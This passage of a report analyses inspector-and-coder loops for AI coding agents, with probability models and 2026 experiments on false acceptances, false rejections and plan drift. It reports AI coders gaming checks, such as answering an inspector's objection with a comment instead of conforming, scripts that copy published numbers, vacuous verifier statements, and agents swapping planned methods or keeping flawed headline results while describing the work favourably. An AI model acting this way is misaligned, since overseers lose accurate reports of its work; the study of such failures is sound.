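The limit barely changes the quality of the accepted code, but it stops the strict inspector from accepting anything on nearly half the tasks. About 76% of the versions still rejected when the limit is reached conform to the plan.

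Which inspector is better therefore depends on what the pipeline does when it runs out of rounds. If it discards unaccepted code, it produces conforming code on many more tasks with the balanced inspector. If it outputs the last version anyway, as the causal pipeline described earlier does, 85.4% of all final versions conform with the strict inspector and 79.5% with the balanced one. The strict inspector does better in this case because its rejections give the coder more chances to repair mistakes, even when it never accepts the result.

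A loop can also finish without its code being right. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) models a coder working with a formal verifier as a four-stage process in which each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. The process is certain to finish eventually, after 4/δ attempts on average. The loops in the first two models are also certain to finish, provided the inspector always has some chance of accepting the code. With the lenient inspector from the first model, more than a quarter of the code they finish with would deviate from the plan.

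### Revising without an inspector

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model a simpler process in which nobody accepts or rejects anything and the model revises every answer in every round. In the notation used here, the share of correct answers after t revisions is

U − (1 − f − b)^t × (U − p), where U = f/(f + b)

With the same f and b as before, U is 85.7%, and 83.4% of the code would conform after two revisions. Both figures are higher than the balanced inspector's 81.9%, so at these rates the pipeline would do better to ignore that inspector's verdicts and always revise. The inspector accepts 30% of deviating versions, which ends work on them too soon.

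This comparison may somewhat understate the inspector's value. The coder repairs 60% of deviating code, possibly because of the inspector's comments, and f could be much lower without them. A pipeline could keep the comments and ignore the verdicts, but comments on conforming code might then raise b.

Constant revision is much more dangerous when the code is already good. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the condition for one round of revision to help on average:

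f > b × p/(1 − p)

If 60% of the code conforms, f has to exceed 1.5 times b. If 95% conforms, f has to exceed 19 times b, which is impossible if the coder breaks 10% of conforming code. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same base-rate effect in self-correction. Reitich illustrates it with GPT-4's published results on 200 arithmetic word problems. After the model reviewed its own answers, the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers had been wrong to begin with, so the model must have made between 8 and 17 correct ones wrong.

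An inspector relaxes this condition by sending back only some of the code. Revision after a rejection improves the average version if

(1 − a)f(1 − p) > rbp

With the balanced inspector, revision does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 93% of the versions conform, compared with 86% when the coder revises everything. If 95% conform, revision does slightly more harm than good, but reducing the false rejection rate from 30% to 5% would make it helpful again. A low false rejection rate therefore becomes more important late in a project, when most of the code conforms.

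### Why f and b do not stay constant

Yang and colleagues tested their formula over five rounds on eight data sets, including one of programming problems. They estimated the two chances from a single round of revision, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier and revised by answering the question again, without comments from an inspector.

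Other studies found that improvement fades quickly. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes and reports almost no gain in information after the first revision. This doesn't by itself contradict a constant f, because gains shrink even when f stays the same. With the rates used here, Yang and colleagues' formula predicts gains of 18 percentage points in the first revision, 5.4 in the second and 1.6 in the third. To tell whether f is falling, a team would have to measure the share of remaining deviations repaired in each round.

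f probably falls with each attempt, because the coder repairs the easy deviations first. If f is 0.6 for every deviation, three attempts repair 94% of them. If f is 0.9 for half of them and 0.3 for the rest, the average still starts at 0.6, but three attempts repair only 83%. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports a difference of this kind between models. DeepSeek, the stronger model, had corrected 20% of its errors after one round and then hardly improved, while GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% by the third. The paper suggests that DeepSeek's remaining errors were harder to fix because far fewer of them were simple slips in calculation.

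The chance of breaking good code, b, depends heavily on what the coder reads. Reitich had a model revise 357 Python programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them (8%), and 100 (28%) when the prompt also included material written by another model. An inspector's comments are also material from another model, so a team should measure b using the comments its coder will actually receive.

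The coder may also learn to satisfy the inspector without following the plan, for example by adding a comment that answers the inspector's objection. This would raise a in later rounds. Suppose the strict inspector accepts 5% of deviating code in the first round but 30% in every later round. With unlimited rounds, conformance would fall from 95.0% to 83.5%.

### Deviations that build up over many rounds

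The third model describes a long project in which the coder refactors or extends code that initially conforms to the plan. In each of N rounds, the coder adds one deviation with chance d, and the inspector misses it with chance m. The model assumes that the rounds are independent, that the coder completely removes any deviation the inspector reports, and that the inspector raises no false alarms.

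If the inspector reads only each round's changes, it has one chance to catch each deviation. A round leaves a hidden deviation with probability dm, so the chance that the project is still clean after N rounds is

(1 − dm)^N

With d = 0.2, m = 0.533 and ten rounds, this is 32%, compared with 11% without an inspector. With the inspector, it keeps falling with each additional round and reaches 10% after 20 rounds.

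If the inspector instead reads the whole project each round, it gets ten chances to catch a deviation from round one, nine for one from round two, and so on. The general formula is

(1 − dM₁)(1 − dM₂) … (1 − dM_N)

where M_j is the chance that the inspector misses the same deviation j times in a row. If the misses are independent, M_j is m^j and the chance of a clean project is about 79%. It also stays close to 79% however many rounds follow, because the inspector eventually catches the old deviations. Most of the remaining risk comes from the last few rounds, so two more inspections at the end, with no new work in between, would raise the figure to about 94%.

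If the inspector always misses the same deviations, rereading the project catches nothing new, and M_j stays at m. The next table includes two intermediate cases.

| What the inspector reads, and how its misses repeat | Chance of a clean project after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Only new changes | 32% |
| Everything, with independent misses | 79% |
| Everything, with misses that follow Han's model at a correlation of 0.3 | 64% |
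| Everything, with a quarter of deviations undetectable and independent misses on the rest | 54% |
| Everything, with the same deviations always missed | 32% |

The two middle cases have almost the same correlation between one inspection and the next, 0.30 and 0.29, yet their results differ by ten percentage points. In the first, nearly every deviation has some chance of detection, while in the second a quarter of deviations have no chance. Han warns that two verdicts on each error are enough to estimate the correlation but not to find a blind spot. In a simulation, errors the inspector never caught and errors it missed 97% of the time looked nearly identical after five verdicts each and became distinguishable only after 50.

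In SCICOQA, recall was lower on longer inputs, so an inspector may miss more when it rereads a whole repository than when it reads a short list of changes. The model does not account for this. If m rose from 0.533 to 0.7, the chance of a clean project under independent misses would fall from 79% to 62%, which is still nearly twice the chance when the inspector reads only the changes.

False alarms do less damage. If the inspector wrongly objects in 30% of rounds and the coder breaks something in a tenth of those cases, d rises by about 0.03 and the 79% falls to about 76%. Real coders can also add several deviations at once or build later code on an early one. If that early deviation is found late, fixing it means rewriting everything that depends on it, so the repair is less likely to succeed.

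Running the inspector after several changes can take less total work than running it after each one. Zhao and colleagues calculate the interval that minimizes total work for a system that returns to the last approved version whenever the inspector rejects the work since then. If each step has a small chance e of going wrong, and an inspection takes as much work as c steps, the best interval is roughly √(c/e) steps. With e = 0.049 and c = 4, this gives about nine steps, while the exact formula gives seven. In a test with GPT-6 Astra on chains of arithmetic steps, also with c = 4, inspecting every eight steps took the least work of the intervals tested.

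The formula assumes an inspector that never makes mistakes, and that test used an ordinary program that could compute the right answer. With an inspector that misses half the deviations, the system would often approve a bad version and later return to it as if it were safe. Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between points in a chain, so even a well-measured average for e, d or p can be badly wrong for a particular step.

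## What inspector errors did in measured coding loops

According to the loop formulas, a false acceptance ends a loop with a deviation still in the code, while a false rejection adds rounds and sometimes breaks good code. Several experiments from 2026 recorded both the inspector's mistakes and the loop's final output.

### Acceptances that ended the work too soon

Reux and colleagues ran their loop on TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in code. In each of 100 tasks, the coder has to change an existing picture, for example by removing the teeth from a shark. The shark's code doesn't make clear which shape is which, so the coder may remove the fins instead. No ordinary test can show whether the new picture is right, so the inspector has to judge the code, the image or both.

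Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemini 3 Flash were coders and inspectors. The inspector gave each picture a score and written feedback, and the loop ended when the picture got full marks or after five rounds. Reux and colleagues tried 20 pairings of coder and inspector, with three runs per task. Eight people rated how well the pictures followed the instruction on a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as perfect. In the next table, acceptance means full marks from the inspector.

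| Coder | Inspector | Inspector saw | Accepted pictures that were perfect | Perfect pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Code | 68% | 97% |
| Gemini | Gemini | Images | 76% | 82% |
| Qwen | Gemini | Code | 53% | 94% |
| Qwen | Gemini | Images | 67% | 92% |
| Qwen | Qwen | Code | 30% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | Images | 32% | 78% |

These inspectors accepted far too much. When Qwen inspected its own work, about 70% of the pictures it accepted weren't perfect, although people had rated some of those 4, a near miss.

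Gemini also appears better in the table at judging its own pictures than Qwen's partly because more of its own pictures were perfect. When Gemini saw only the code, its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.72 for Qwen's pictures and just 0.17 for its own. This fits the earlier finding that a stronger coder's mistakes are harder to catch.

Reux and colleagues consider false acceptance especially harmful because it stops the loop before the coder can fix the picture. Their best evidence comes from an artificial inspector that gave only a score. It compared each picture with ones that people had already rated perfect, which a real pipeline couldn't do. With this inspector, Gemini produced 85 perfect pictures, up from about 75 in its first drafts. Ordinary inspectors added only two to five perfect pictures. They seldom rejected a perfect picture, so most of the difference probably comes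 from flawed pictures that they accepted and the artificial inspector sent back.

Training can make an inspector accept fewer wrong programs, but it can also make it reject more correct ones. *Beyond the Verdict* describes two versions of Arbiter, an inspector for competition programs, one of which lost reward in training whenever it accepted a wrong program. On the harder test set, the published precision and recall imply that this penalty cut false acceptances from 46 to 31 of 420 wrong programs and raised false rejections from 49 to 78 of 210 correct ones. In a loop that starts afresh after each rejection, acceptance would multiply the odds of correct code by 7.0 without the penalty and by 8.5 with it. That is a small gain for so many extra rejections, and *Beyond the Verdict* uses the version without the penalty.

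### Good verdicts and useful feedback

An inspector can judge well and still give the coder little help. Reux and colleagues' artificial inspector, which helped Gemini a lot, added only about two perfect pictures for Qwen. Comments from Gemini helped Qwen much more, raising its total from 20–24 to 33–36. A weak coder mainly needs to know what to change, which matters less to a strong coder than having an inspector that stops at the right time.

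Another artificial inspector rejected everything with the same message, that the change hadn't been applied. This helped Qwen about as much as inspecting its own work did, but it made Gemini's results worse. The earlier condition for constant revision explains the difference. If 22% of pictures are already perfect, revision helps only if the chance of repairing a bad picture is more than 0.28 times the chance of spoiling a good one. If 75% are already perfect, the chance of repair must be more than three times the chance of spoiling.

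Reux and colleagues also read the feedback in 138 revision steps. Some of it described things that weren't in the picture or misread the instruction. Correct feedback often failed too, because it was vague, gave no direction, covered only some of the problems or strayed from the original request. Pictures became perfect only after feedback that avoided all four faults. Qwen also failed to apply some good advice or made invisible changes, such as reformatting the code, so most revisions made the picture neither better nor worse.

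Arbiter shows that an imperfect judge can give useful feedback. GPT-OSS-120B wrote solutions to problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics and revised them using feedback from either Arbiter or the official judging system. Its expected score was 385.46 points with Arbiter, enough for a gold medal, and 334.6 with the official system. The official verdicts define correctness but usually come without an explanation or a failing input. Arbiter is sometimes wrong, but when it rejects a program, it describes the suspected fault and tries to supply an input that triggers it.

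Both versions could make at most 50 official submissions per problem. Arbiter's feedback doesn't count toward that limit, so some of its advantage may come from extra chances to revise.

### When the inspector rejects correct code

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CP-AGENT*, measured how false rejections affected the final result. Their agent, CP-Agent, solves programming-contest problems. Once a draft passes the public tests, the agent generates up to 32 more inputs. It gets the expected outputs from 16 slow but simple programs that a model also wrote, and keeps a test only if at least nine of them agree.

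These generated tests act as a fallible inspector. Wang and colleagues tried them on 117 programs that had passed the public tests, 66 of them correct and 51 wrong. The generated tests caught 40 of the wrong programs but also rejected 19 of the correct ones, a false rejection rate of 28.8%. Most of the faulty checks that Liu and colleagues found in their software tasks also rejected good work.

Wang and colleagues then ran the full agent twice on each of the 19 cases from the same starting point, once with the generated tests and once without.

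| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Succeeded with or without the generated tests | 14 |
| Failed with or without them | 5 |
| Succeeded without them but failed with them | 0 |

The agent lost no solutions because of the faulty tests, but the 14 successful cases took 5.64 more steps on average when the tests were present.

The agent could recover because it had a second way to run code. Its Hypothesis Prober tool lets it write short programs to check a specific claim, such as whether a formula agrees with brute force on small inputs. When a generated test fails, the agent can investigate before it changes anything.

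In one problem, about choosing where to buy an apartment, a correct solution based on a formula failed several generated tests. The agent compared the formula with brute force on small cases, then on duplicates and edge cases. It also looked for counterexamples and for rounding and arithmetic mistakes. Finding no errors, it kept the formula, and the official judge accepted the solution. If the inspector had only given an opinion, the agent could not have settled the disagreement.

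This is good evidence that a coder can succeed despite false alarms, but the sample is small. Only the 14 cases that succeeded without the faulty tests could have revealed harm, and zero losses in 14 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 19%. Wang and colleagues also didn't repeat the replay without the Hypothesis Prober, so the only evidence for its role is a plausible mechanism and one recorded example. The five other cases apparently also began with correct code but failed even without the faulty tests, so something else in the loop must have gone wrong.

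The generated tests were still worth having overall. They raised the number of problems solved from 74 to 77 of 167, though the cost per problem rose from 2.7 to 4.3 cents. Simply running the public tests had helped far more, raising the total from 43 to 73.

Other coders are easier to mislead. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-7B revise Python functions three times, whether or not they were already correct. When the model was given accurate test results for the current version, 82.0% of the functions were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two. By then, 84.7% had been correct at some point, so 17.4% had been correct but no longer were.

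The damage was worse when the feedback described an older version of the code. In one case, the coder had fixed a function that shifted letters by 12 places instead of 4, then received the old failure report again and restored the 12. In a controlled test, Qwen2.5-14B broke 4 of 135 correct functions when it revised them using current results, and 34 of 135 when it used an outdated failure report from a wrong version. A pipeline can prevent this mistake by attaching each inspection report to the version it describes.

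Gao and colleagues also tried keeping the last good version and refusing any revision that failed an extra set of tests. This stopped the coder from breaking any correct function, but the coder also repaired fewer of the wrong ones.

Later rounds sometimes correct errors that earlier rounds introduced. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a reviewer whose suggested fix introduced a new error, which the next run of the code exposed. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) counted 2,639 cases in which repairs to cloud configuration code made a previously passing security check fail, and only 36.6% of those checks passed again in a later round. Some checks on access permissions kept switching between pass and fail, apparently because the model had no solution that satisfied them all.

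### Taking the inspector out of the loop

*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers removed one inspector at a time. The five research pipelines described earlier lack such an experiment. The paper's agent, Artisan, writes scripts that reproduce the tables in research papers. An output judge checks the script's results, and a method judge checks how the script gets them.

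| Problem with the final scripts | Full system | Without the judge concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 4 | 13 (no output judge) |
| Results didn't match | 10 | 19 (no output judge) |
| Copied the results from the paper | 2 | 21 (no method judge) |

The agent could have run its own scripts without an output judge, but requiring the check before submission had a large effect. The method judge matters even more for conformance, because comparing outputs with the table can't catch a script that simply prints the published numbers.

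Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed a stricter kind of inspector from their system, Forge. In Forge, Claude Opus 4.8 writes Java controllers for machines such as a ground robot and an underwater vehicle. Forge translates the Java into formal models, which three verification programs check. Dafny checks individual transitions between the controller's modes, FDR4 checks for ways the whole controller could get stuck, and Isabelle proves properties of its structure. Forge returns each failure to Claude with instructions for fixing it.

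| Feedback to the coder | Runs | Runs that ended with verified code |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt only | 30 | 0 |
| Compilation and translation errors only | 15 | 0 |
| The same, plus verification failures | 15 | 15 |

With full feedback, every run reached verified code in two or three rounds, and no round broke a check that had passed in an earlier one. When the feedback left out verification failures, the loop stopped as soon as the code compiled and Forge could translate it. All 15 of the resulting programs still failed at least one verifier. Six failed only Dafny's check and two failed only Isabelle's, so dropping either verifier would have let some of these programs pass.

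This result is partly due to the design, because the full loop had to continue until the code passed the verifiers, while the restricted loop stopped after one or two rounds because nothing prompted it to continue. The useful findings are that the weaker checks passed unverified code every time and that the coder could fix that code quickly when told what was wrong.

Verification also didn't prove that the code followed its plan. Forge derives its formal models from the Java, so a controller that consistently used the wrong turning distance could probably pass. A separate check confirms only that each requirement has some corresponding code. Isabelle also rejected one controller because its final mode contained no instructions, although Wei and colleagues describe that behaviour as benign. Some of the failures may therefore have come from the proof's constraints rather than from faults in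 the code.

An early version of Forge generated some trivially true statements, which the formal verifiers passed without proving anything. The loop could therefore have falsely reported success in its first round. Wei and colleagues replaced those statements and added an audit to catch similar ones.

### A refactoring with 17 inspection passes

The longest sequence of inspections comes from a single project. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change to an AI coding assistant of about 718,000 lines that runs inside a text editor. Closing a panel used to end the AI request running in it. The new version had to keep the request running and, when the user reopened the panel, reconnect it without losing or repeating any text. Much of the existing code assumed that the panel would stay open.

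An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a plan from Abenhaïm's description. In 14 further sessions, it compared the plan with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. It found nothing to correct in the last session, so Abenhaïm froze the plan. The agent then wrote the code in less than two and a half hours and fixed the compilation and unit-test errors in a separate session.

Then the inspections began. In each pass, a fresh session of the same agent compared the code with the frozen plan and corrected the deviations it reported. The 17 passes made 116 corrections:

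| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 10 | 12 | 9 | 21 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Abenhaïm stopped after two empty passes in a row, then ran the program for the first time. It behaved as planned. The existing unit tests found no regressions, and no bugs appeared in about 30 later sessions of use. The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430, and no person reviewed the code.

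The change was complicated, so it is impressive that it worked on its first manual run. But nobody ran the program earlier, so there is no way to know how much the inspections contributed. It might have worked just as well after pass 3, or without any inspection.

The number of corrections doesn't show how often the inspector was wrong. The agent both reported and fixed the deviations, and nobody independently counted how many were real, so a false rejection would appear in the table as another correction. Nobody independently searched for remaining deviations either. Thirty sessions without a bug are compatible with failures in up to about 10% of sessions, and the hardest part of this task involved timing problems, which may appear only rarely.

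This is also a single project with no comparison, reported by the person who built the agent and whose company distributes it. Abenhaïm acknowledges these limits. The session logs and finished program are public, so anyone can check that a request survives when its panel is closed. But the program's source code is private, so outsiders can't inspect it for deviations.

### What two empty passes show

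When a pass finds no deviations, either the code conforms to the plan or the inspector missed every deviation. Suppose k deviations remain and a pass finds each one with probability q, independently of the others and of earlier passes. Then the probability that two passes in a row find nothing is (1 − q)^(2k).

| Chance of finding each deviation per pass | 1 deviation left | 3 left | 10 left |
|---|---|---|---|
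| 50% | 25% | 1.6% | about 0.0001% |
| 20% | 64% | 26% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 90% | 74% | 36% |

Two passes that find nothing are therefore good evidence against many easily found deviations, but weak evidence against a few subtle ones. The evidence is weaker still if the inspector consistently misses certain kinds of deviation.

In Abenhaïm's project, corrections jumped to ten in pass 15. If those ten deviations had been in the code from the start, the first 14 passes missed all of them. A deviation that each pass has a 50% chance of finding would survive 14 passes about once in 16,000 times, while one with a 5% chance would survive almost half the time. So the ten would belong in the bottom row of the table, and more like them could easily have survived passes 16 and 17.

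Corrections made in earlier passes may instead have created the ten deviations. The agent would then still have been damaging the code late in the process, but the two empty passes would be more reassuring. Pass 16 was the first check of the latest corrections, and pass 17 was a second check of the same code. Another possibility is that one discovery led to a group of related edits. Abenhaïm doesn't say which explanation is right, but someone could trace the ten corrections through the published logs.

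Pass 5 found only two deviations, but later passes made another 62 corrections, more than half the total, so a first drop in findings is not a good reason to stop. Passes 16 and 17, which found nothing, may not have been equally thorough, since their logs have 6 and 21 pages.

The plan had to meet a lower standard than the code. Abenhaïm froze it after one pass that found nothing to correct, and the pass before that had made eight corrections. Any mistake left in the plan would have become part of what all 17 inspections checked the code against.

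*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another project that stopped in its ninth round, after a single pass that found nothing, because further passes were expensive. It recommends that future work require two such passes in a row, since a language model can give a different answer each time. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), the loop ends only if a reviewer finds no flaws on its first reading and a second model, the critic, agrees immediately. If they need any discussion, the coder revises the work and the review starts again.

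Strict rules like these require more passes when the inspector raises false alarms. If e is the chance that the inspector correctly reports nothing on conforming code, getting two empty passes in a row takes (1 + e)/e² passes on average. That is about 2.3 passes if e is 90%, but more than 14 if it is 30%.

Planting known deviations in a copy of the code, as described earlier, would help a team judge how much an empty pass means.

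## How research code departs from its plan over many rounds

Research code often departs from its plan because something goes wrong while the coder tries to follow it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, from January 2026, describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper with little human help. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the ideas, hypotheses and plans, and evaluated the results. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the experiments. Three attempts failed, and the paper lists implementation drift among the main causes of all three. It doesn't list drift for the fourth, which produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted.

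### From a slow training run to a different method

One of the failed projects combined two published methods: a world model, which is a network that predicts what an environment will do next, and differentiable tree search, which looks ahead through possible actions and uses errors in the resulting plan to adjust the network. The project's main idea was to train the two together so that the world model would become most accurate where accuracy mattered for planning.

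Claude Code wrote a planner that handled one state at a time, but its training loop worked on whole batches of states. This multiplied the computation, and after an hour the run had completed less than 1% of its steps. The cloud service also limited how long a job could run. Claude Code treated the slow run as an error to fix and rewrote the training script around an actor-critic method, a standard technique in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. This method wasn't in the plan, and the new script no longer used tree search. Claude Code said the new script kept the "joint optimization" idea and was far more efficient.

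That account was partly true, because the new code still trained some components together. An inspector that checked only for joint training could have passed the code.

The pipeline's evaluation agent noticed the change but reported it only after the experiment had run. It said that the method's name no longer fitted the algorithm and that the switch was a significant deviation. It also called the change pragmatic and technically sound, and it asked for better documentation instead of a return to the plan. The problem would not have shown in the scores, since the new method and the baseline both avoided every catastrophe in a very simple test environment.

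The main idea of another failed project was to train a world model to reproduce what a vision-language model extracts from an image, instead of the image's pixels. Claude Code added a single call to detach(), which stops training signals from passing back through that point in the program. The new loss was still in the code, but it could no longer train the part of the network it was meant to train.

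That project's code also passed rewards of zero to a network that was supposed to learn from real ones, and the baseline performed 95% below its established level. The evaluation agent rated the implementation's fidelity as low. The plan itself assumed training on a fixed set of recorded data, but the chosen baseline has to collect new data as it learns, so code that followed the plan would probably have failed too.

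The third failure came from asking for a complicated multi-agent system in a single file. In two runs, the coder wrote a simplified version and said so in the comments, calling one a reference prototype and the other a skeleton.

The successful project also changed direction, but it recorded the change in its plan. Its first experiment showed that a proposed signal for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) didn't work well, so a Revision Agent rewrote the idea and the hypotheses to investigate why. Rewriting a hypothesis after seeing the results has its own risks, but it left a written plan that an inspector could check the code against.

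Four projects are too few to show how common drift is. The researchers also added safeguards as they went, such as checking code before running it and keeping settings in a shared file, but didn't test whether each one helped.

### Scoring how closely an agent follows a procedure

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance on a much larger scale, using 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix reported software bugs. The plan in this study is a procedure rather than a description of the finished code. The agent should find the relevant files, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. Because an agent can skip a step and still write a correct patch, the study measures how well agents follow instructions during a long run and provides only indirect evidence about deviations in code.

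The researchers assigned each action to a phase and calculated three scores:

- Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that the agent performs at least once.
- Order compliance is the largest number of phases that the agent starts in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that are in the plan, the run or both.

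The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together. An agent that reproduces the bug before looking at the files, then patches and validates, scores 1, 3/4 and 1, or 0.91 overall. An agent that goes straight from the files to the patch and stops there scores 1/2, 1/2 and 1, or 0.63 overall. Each skipped phase counts twice, because a phase that never happens can't be in the right order either.

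It also penalises useful additions. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini lost points for running the project's existing tests, which is good practice but wasn't in the procedure.

| Model | How it departed from the procedure | Compliance when it fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Performed the phases in order but added others | Higher (p = 0.00001) |
| GPT-5 mini | Often skipped reproducing the bug, especially on easy problems | Lower, but possibly by chance (p = 0.285) |
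| DeepSeek-V3 | Added almost nothing but skipped or reordered phases | Higher, but possibly by chance (p = 0.60) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Had the lowest compliance on both phases and order | Higher (p = 0.032) |

These comparisons don't show that compliance causes success. GPT-5 mini followed the procedure more closely on hard problems, which it was also more likely to fail.

Experiments that changed the instructions are more informative. Removing the procedure from the instructions reduced the number of bugs each model fixed. Repeating the procedure every five steps increased the number fixed for all four models, but clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues suggest that the original instructions lose influence as error messages and file contents fill the model's context. The benefit of reminders fits that explanation, and reminders take very little to add.

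Following the procedure sometimes did harm. Each model failed to fix between 11 and 34 bugs with the procedure that it fixed without it. When the researchers counted only bugs with consistent results across repeated runs, between 4 and 16 of these remained. For these bugs, the models had written faulty reproduction tests and then kept revising their patches to pass them. When they weren't told to write a reproduction test, they wrote a correct patch directly, though they may have remembered some fixes from training.

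All four models date from 2025 or earlier. Their compliance fell by 13% on average on a harder benchmark, but that figure comes from only 31 problems.

### Plan-code mismatches in 800 research runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurement for research agents. Its collection, AutoResearchEval, contains 100 tasks based on published papers from seven scientific fields. Eight combinations of a model and a coding tool each attempted every task once, which gave 800 runs averaging 92 steps. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and GPT-5 mini. In each run, the agent proposed a hypothesis, searched for evidence, wrote and ran code, analysed the results, wrote a paper and reviewed it.

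Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures they found into 45 patterns. A judging agent then searched all 800 runs for these patterns and found 12,712 instances, or about 16 per run. The next table lists the patterns most relevant here.

| Pattern | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent identified a serious flaw in its review but didn't fix it | 660 | 82.5% |
| The code differed fundamentally from the proposed method | 577 | 72.1% |
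| The final review missed a fatal flaw | 502 | 62.8% |
| An early error spread to later stages | 190 | 23.8% |
| The agent gradually strayed from its original goal | 62 | 7.8% |
| The review invented a flaw in correct work | 3 | 0.4% |

In most runs, the code departed from the proposed method. This happened in 63% of runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 87% with Qwen3.7-Max. GPT-5 mini had the lowest mismatch rate, 54%, but it gave up early in 44% of its runs, so there may have been less code to compare.

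In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that it used second-order equations to predict how two orbiting bodies spiral together, but its code used a hand-written polynomial instead of the published second-order calculation. The paper's main conclusion was that second-order effects are essential, but the polynomial's coefficients determined the size of those effects.

The 72.1% includes more than one kind of mismatch, because Fei and colleagues also use this category for papers that describe a procedure the code never carried out. Some of those mismatches may have arisen because the coder departed from its plan, and others because the paper misdescribed the work.

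Goal drift was much rarer, at 7.8%, because most agents with the wrong goal had it from the start. For those runs, inspecting the first draft carefully would help more than watching for gradual change. But goal drift concerns the research question, so the 7.8% figure doesn't show how many of the method mismatches developed gradually.

One run that did drift simulated people and AI systems processing archives. The agent, Qwen3.7-Max, got a usable result, decided that its measure was flawed and built a second version. That version was too slow, so the agent began to simplify it. Each decision was defensible, but together they meant that the run ended before the agent had submitted anything.

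Revisions also introduced errors that carried into later stages. In a weather-forecasting task, a program crashed because two arrays had incompatible shapes. In fixing this, Qwen3.7-Max corrected the numerator of a fraction but not the denominator, which still used the 121 latitudes instead of the 240 longitudes. This made every reported forecast error √(240/121), or about 1.41, times too large, so the main result was 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9. Comparisons between forecasting systems still looked right because the same factor applied to all of them, so an inspector that checked only the ranking would have missed the bug.

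Another run closely resembles the switch to actor-critic. GLM-5.2 was restoring damaged images with a strong existing model when the program slowed down and then hung. GLM-5.2 blamed the graphics hardware and replaced the model with weaker networks that it trained itself. The cause was leftover processes from jobs GLM-5.2 had killed, which it recognised at one point in its own log. An inspector that only compared the code with the plan could report the substitution, but it would need the logs to see that the change was unnecessary.

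### What the agents' own reviews caught

The final reviews often found real problems and almost never reported false ones, but they missed a fatal flaw in 62.8% of runs. Agents left a known flaw uncorrected in 82.5% of runs, so at least 45% of runs had both failures.

An agent forecasting the energy used for heating and cooling reported that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%, but the neural network was barely better than predicting the average every time. In its own review, the agent wrote that the baseline was almost certainly broken and called the headline finding "uninterpretable", yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

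Fei and colleagues take such cases as evidence that agents can't turn a correct judgement into a correction. But the instructions they gave the agents may explain part of the result. In the final stage, they told the agent to add a peer review naming the single weakest point and the evidence that would change the verdict. They didn't tell it to fix the problem, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly could end up among the 82.5%.

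A pipeline could block the paper until the agent corrects the flaw or changes the claim. This seems sensible, but the study didn't test it. The study also doesn't report how many of the 577 plan-code mismatches the reviews noticed, so the miss rate for mismatches alone is unknown.

### How far to trust the 72%

The judging agent ran on Claude Opus 5. It could read each run's code, logs, data and paper, and could repeat suspicious calculations. Three experts labelled 50 runs to test it. For comparison, the same model judged those runs in a single call that contained only the transcript.

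| Measure of agreement with the experts | Single call on the transcript | Agent with all the files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Recall | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Access to the files probably helped a lot, because a transcript may not show that the paper contradicts the code. But the agent also worked from a detailed rubric, which may account for some of the improvement.

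These figures are for all 45 patterns combined. If the judge was as accurate on plan-code mismatches as on the average pattern, the true number of runs with a mismatch would be 577 × 0.854 / 0.807, or about 611 (76% of runs). This is close to the reported 72.1% because false reports and misses nearly cancel out. Nobody has published the judge's accuracy on this pattern alone, and averages are especially unreliable for rare patterns such as goal drift.

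The judge's procedure may also have inflated the counts. An automatic check normally rejected any analysis that listed fewer than 28 problems, and the next attempt had to list at least five more than the last. This prevented superficial reading, but it may also have led the judge to report minor weaknesses as failures. A separate labelling step, which could discard problems that fitted no pattern, would have removed some of these. The experts had also used the same 50 runs to refine the categories, so agreement on new runs might be lower. The study is good evidence that mismatches are very common in these agents' work, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

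### Tracing an error to the stage that caused it

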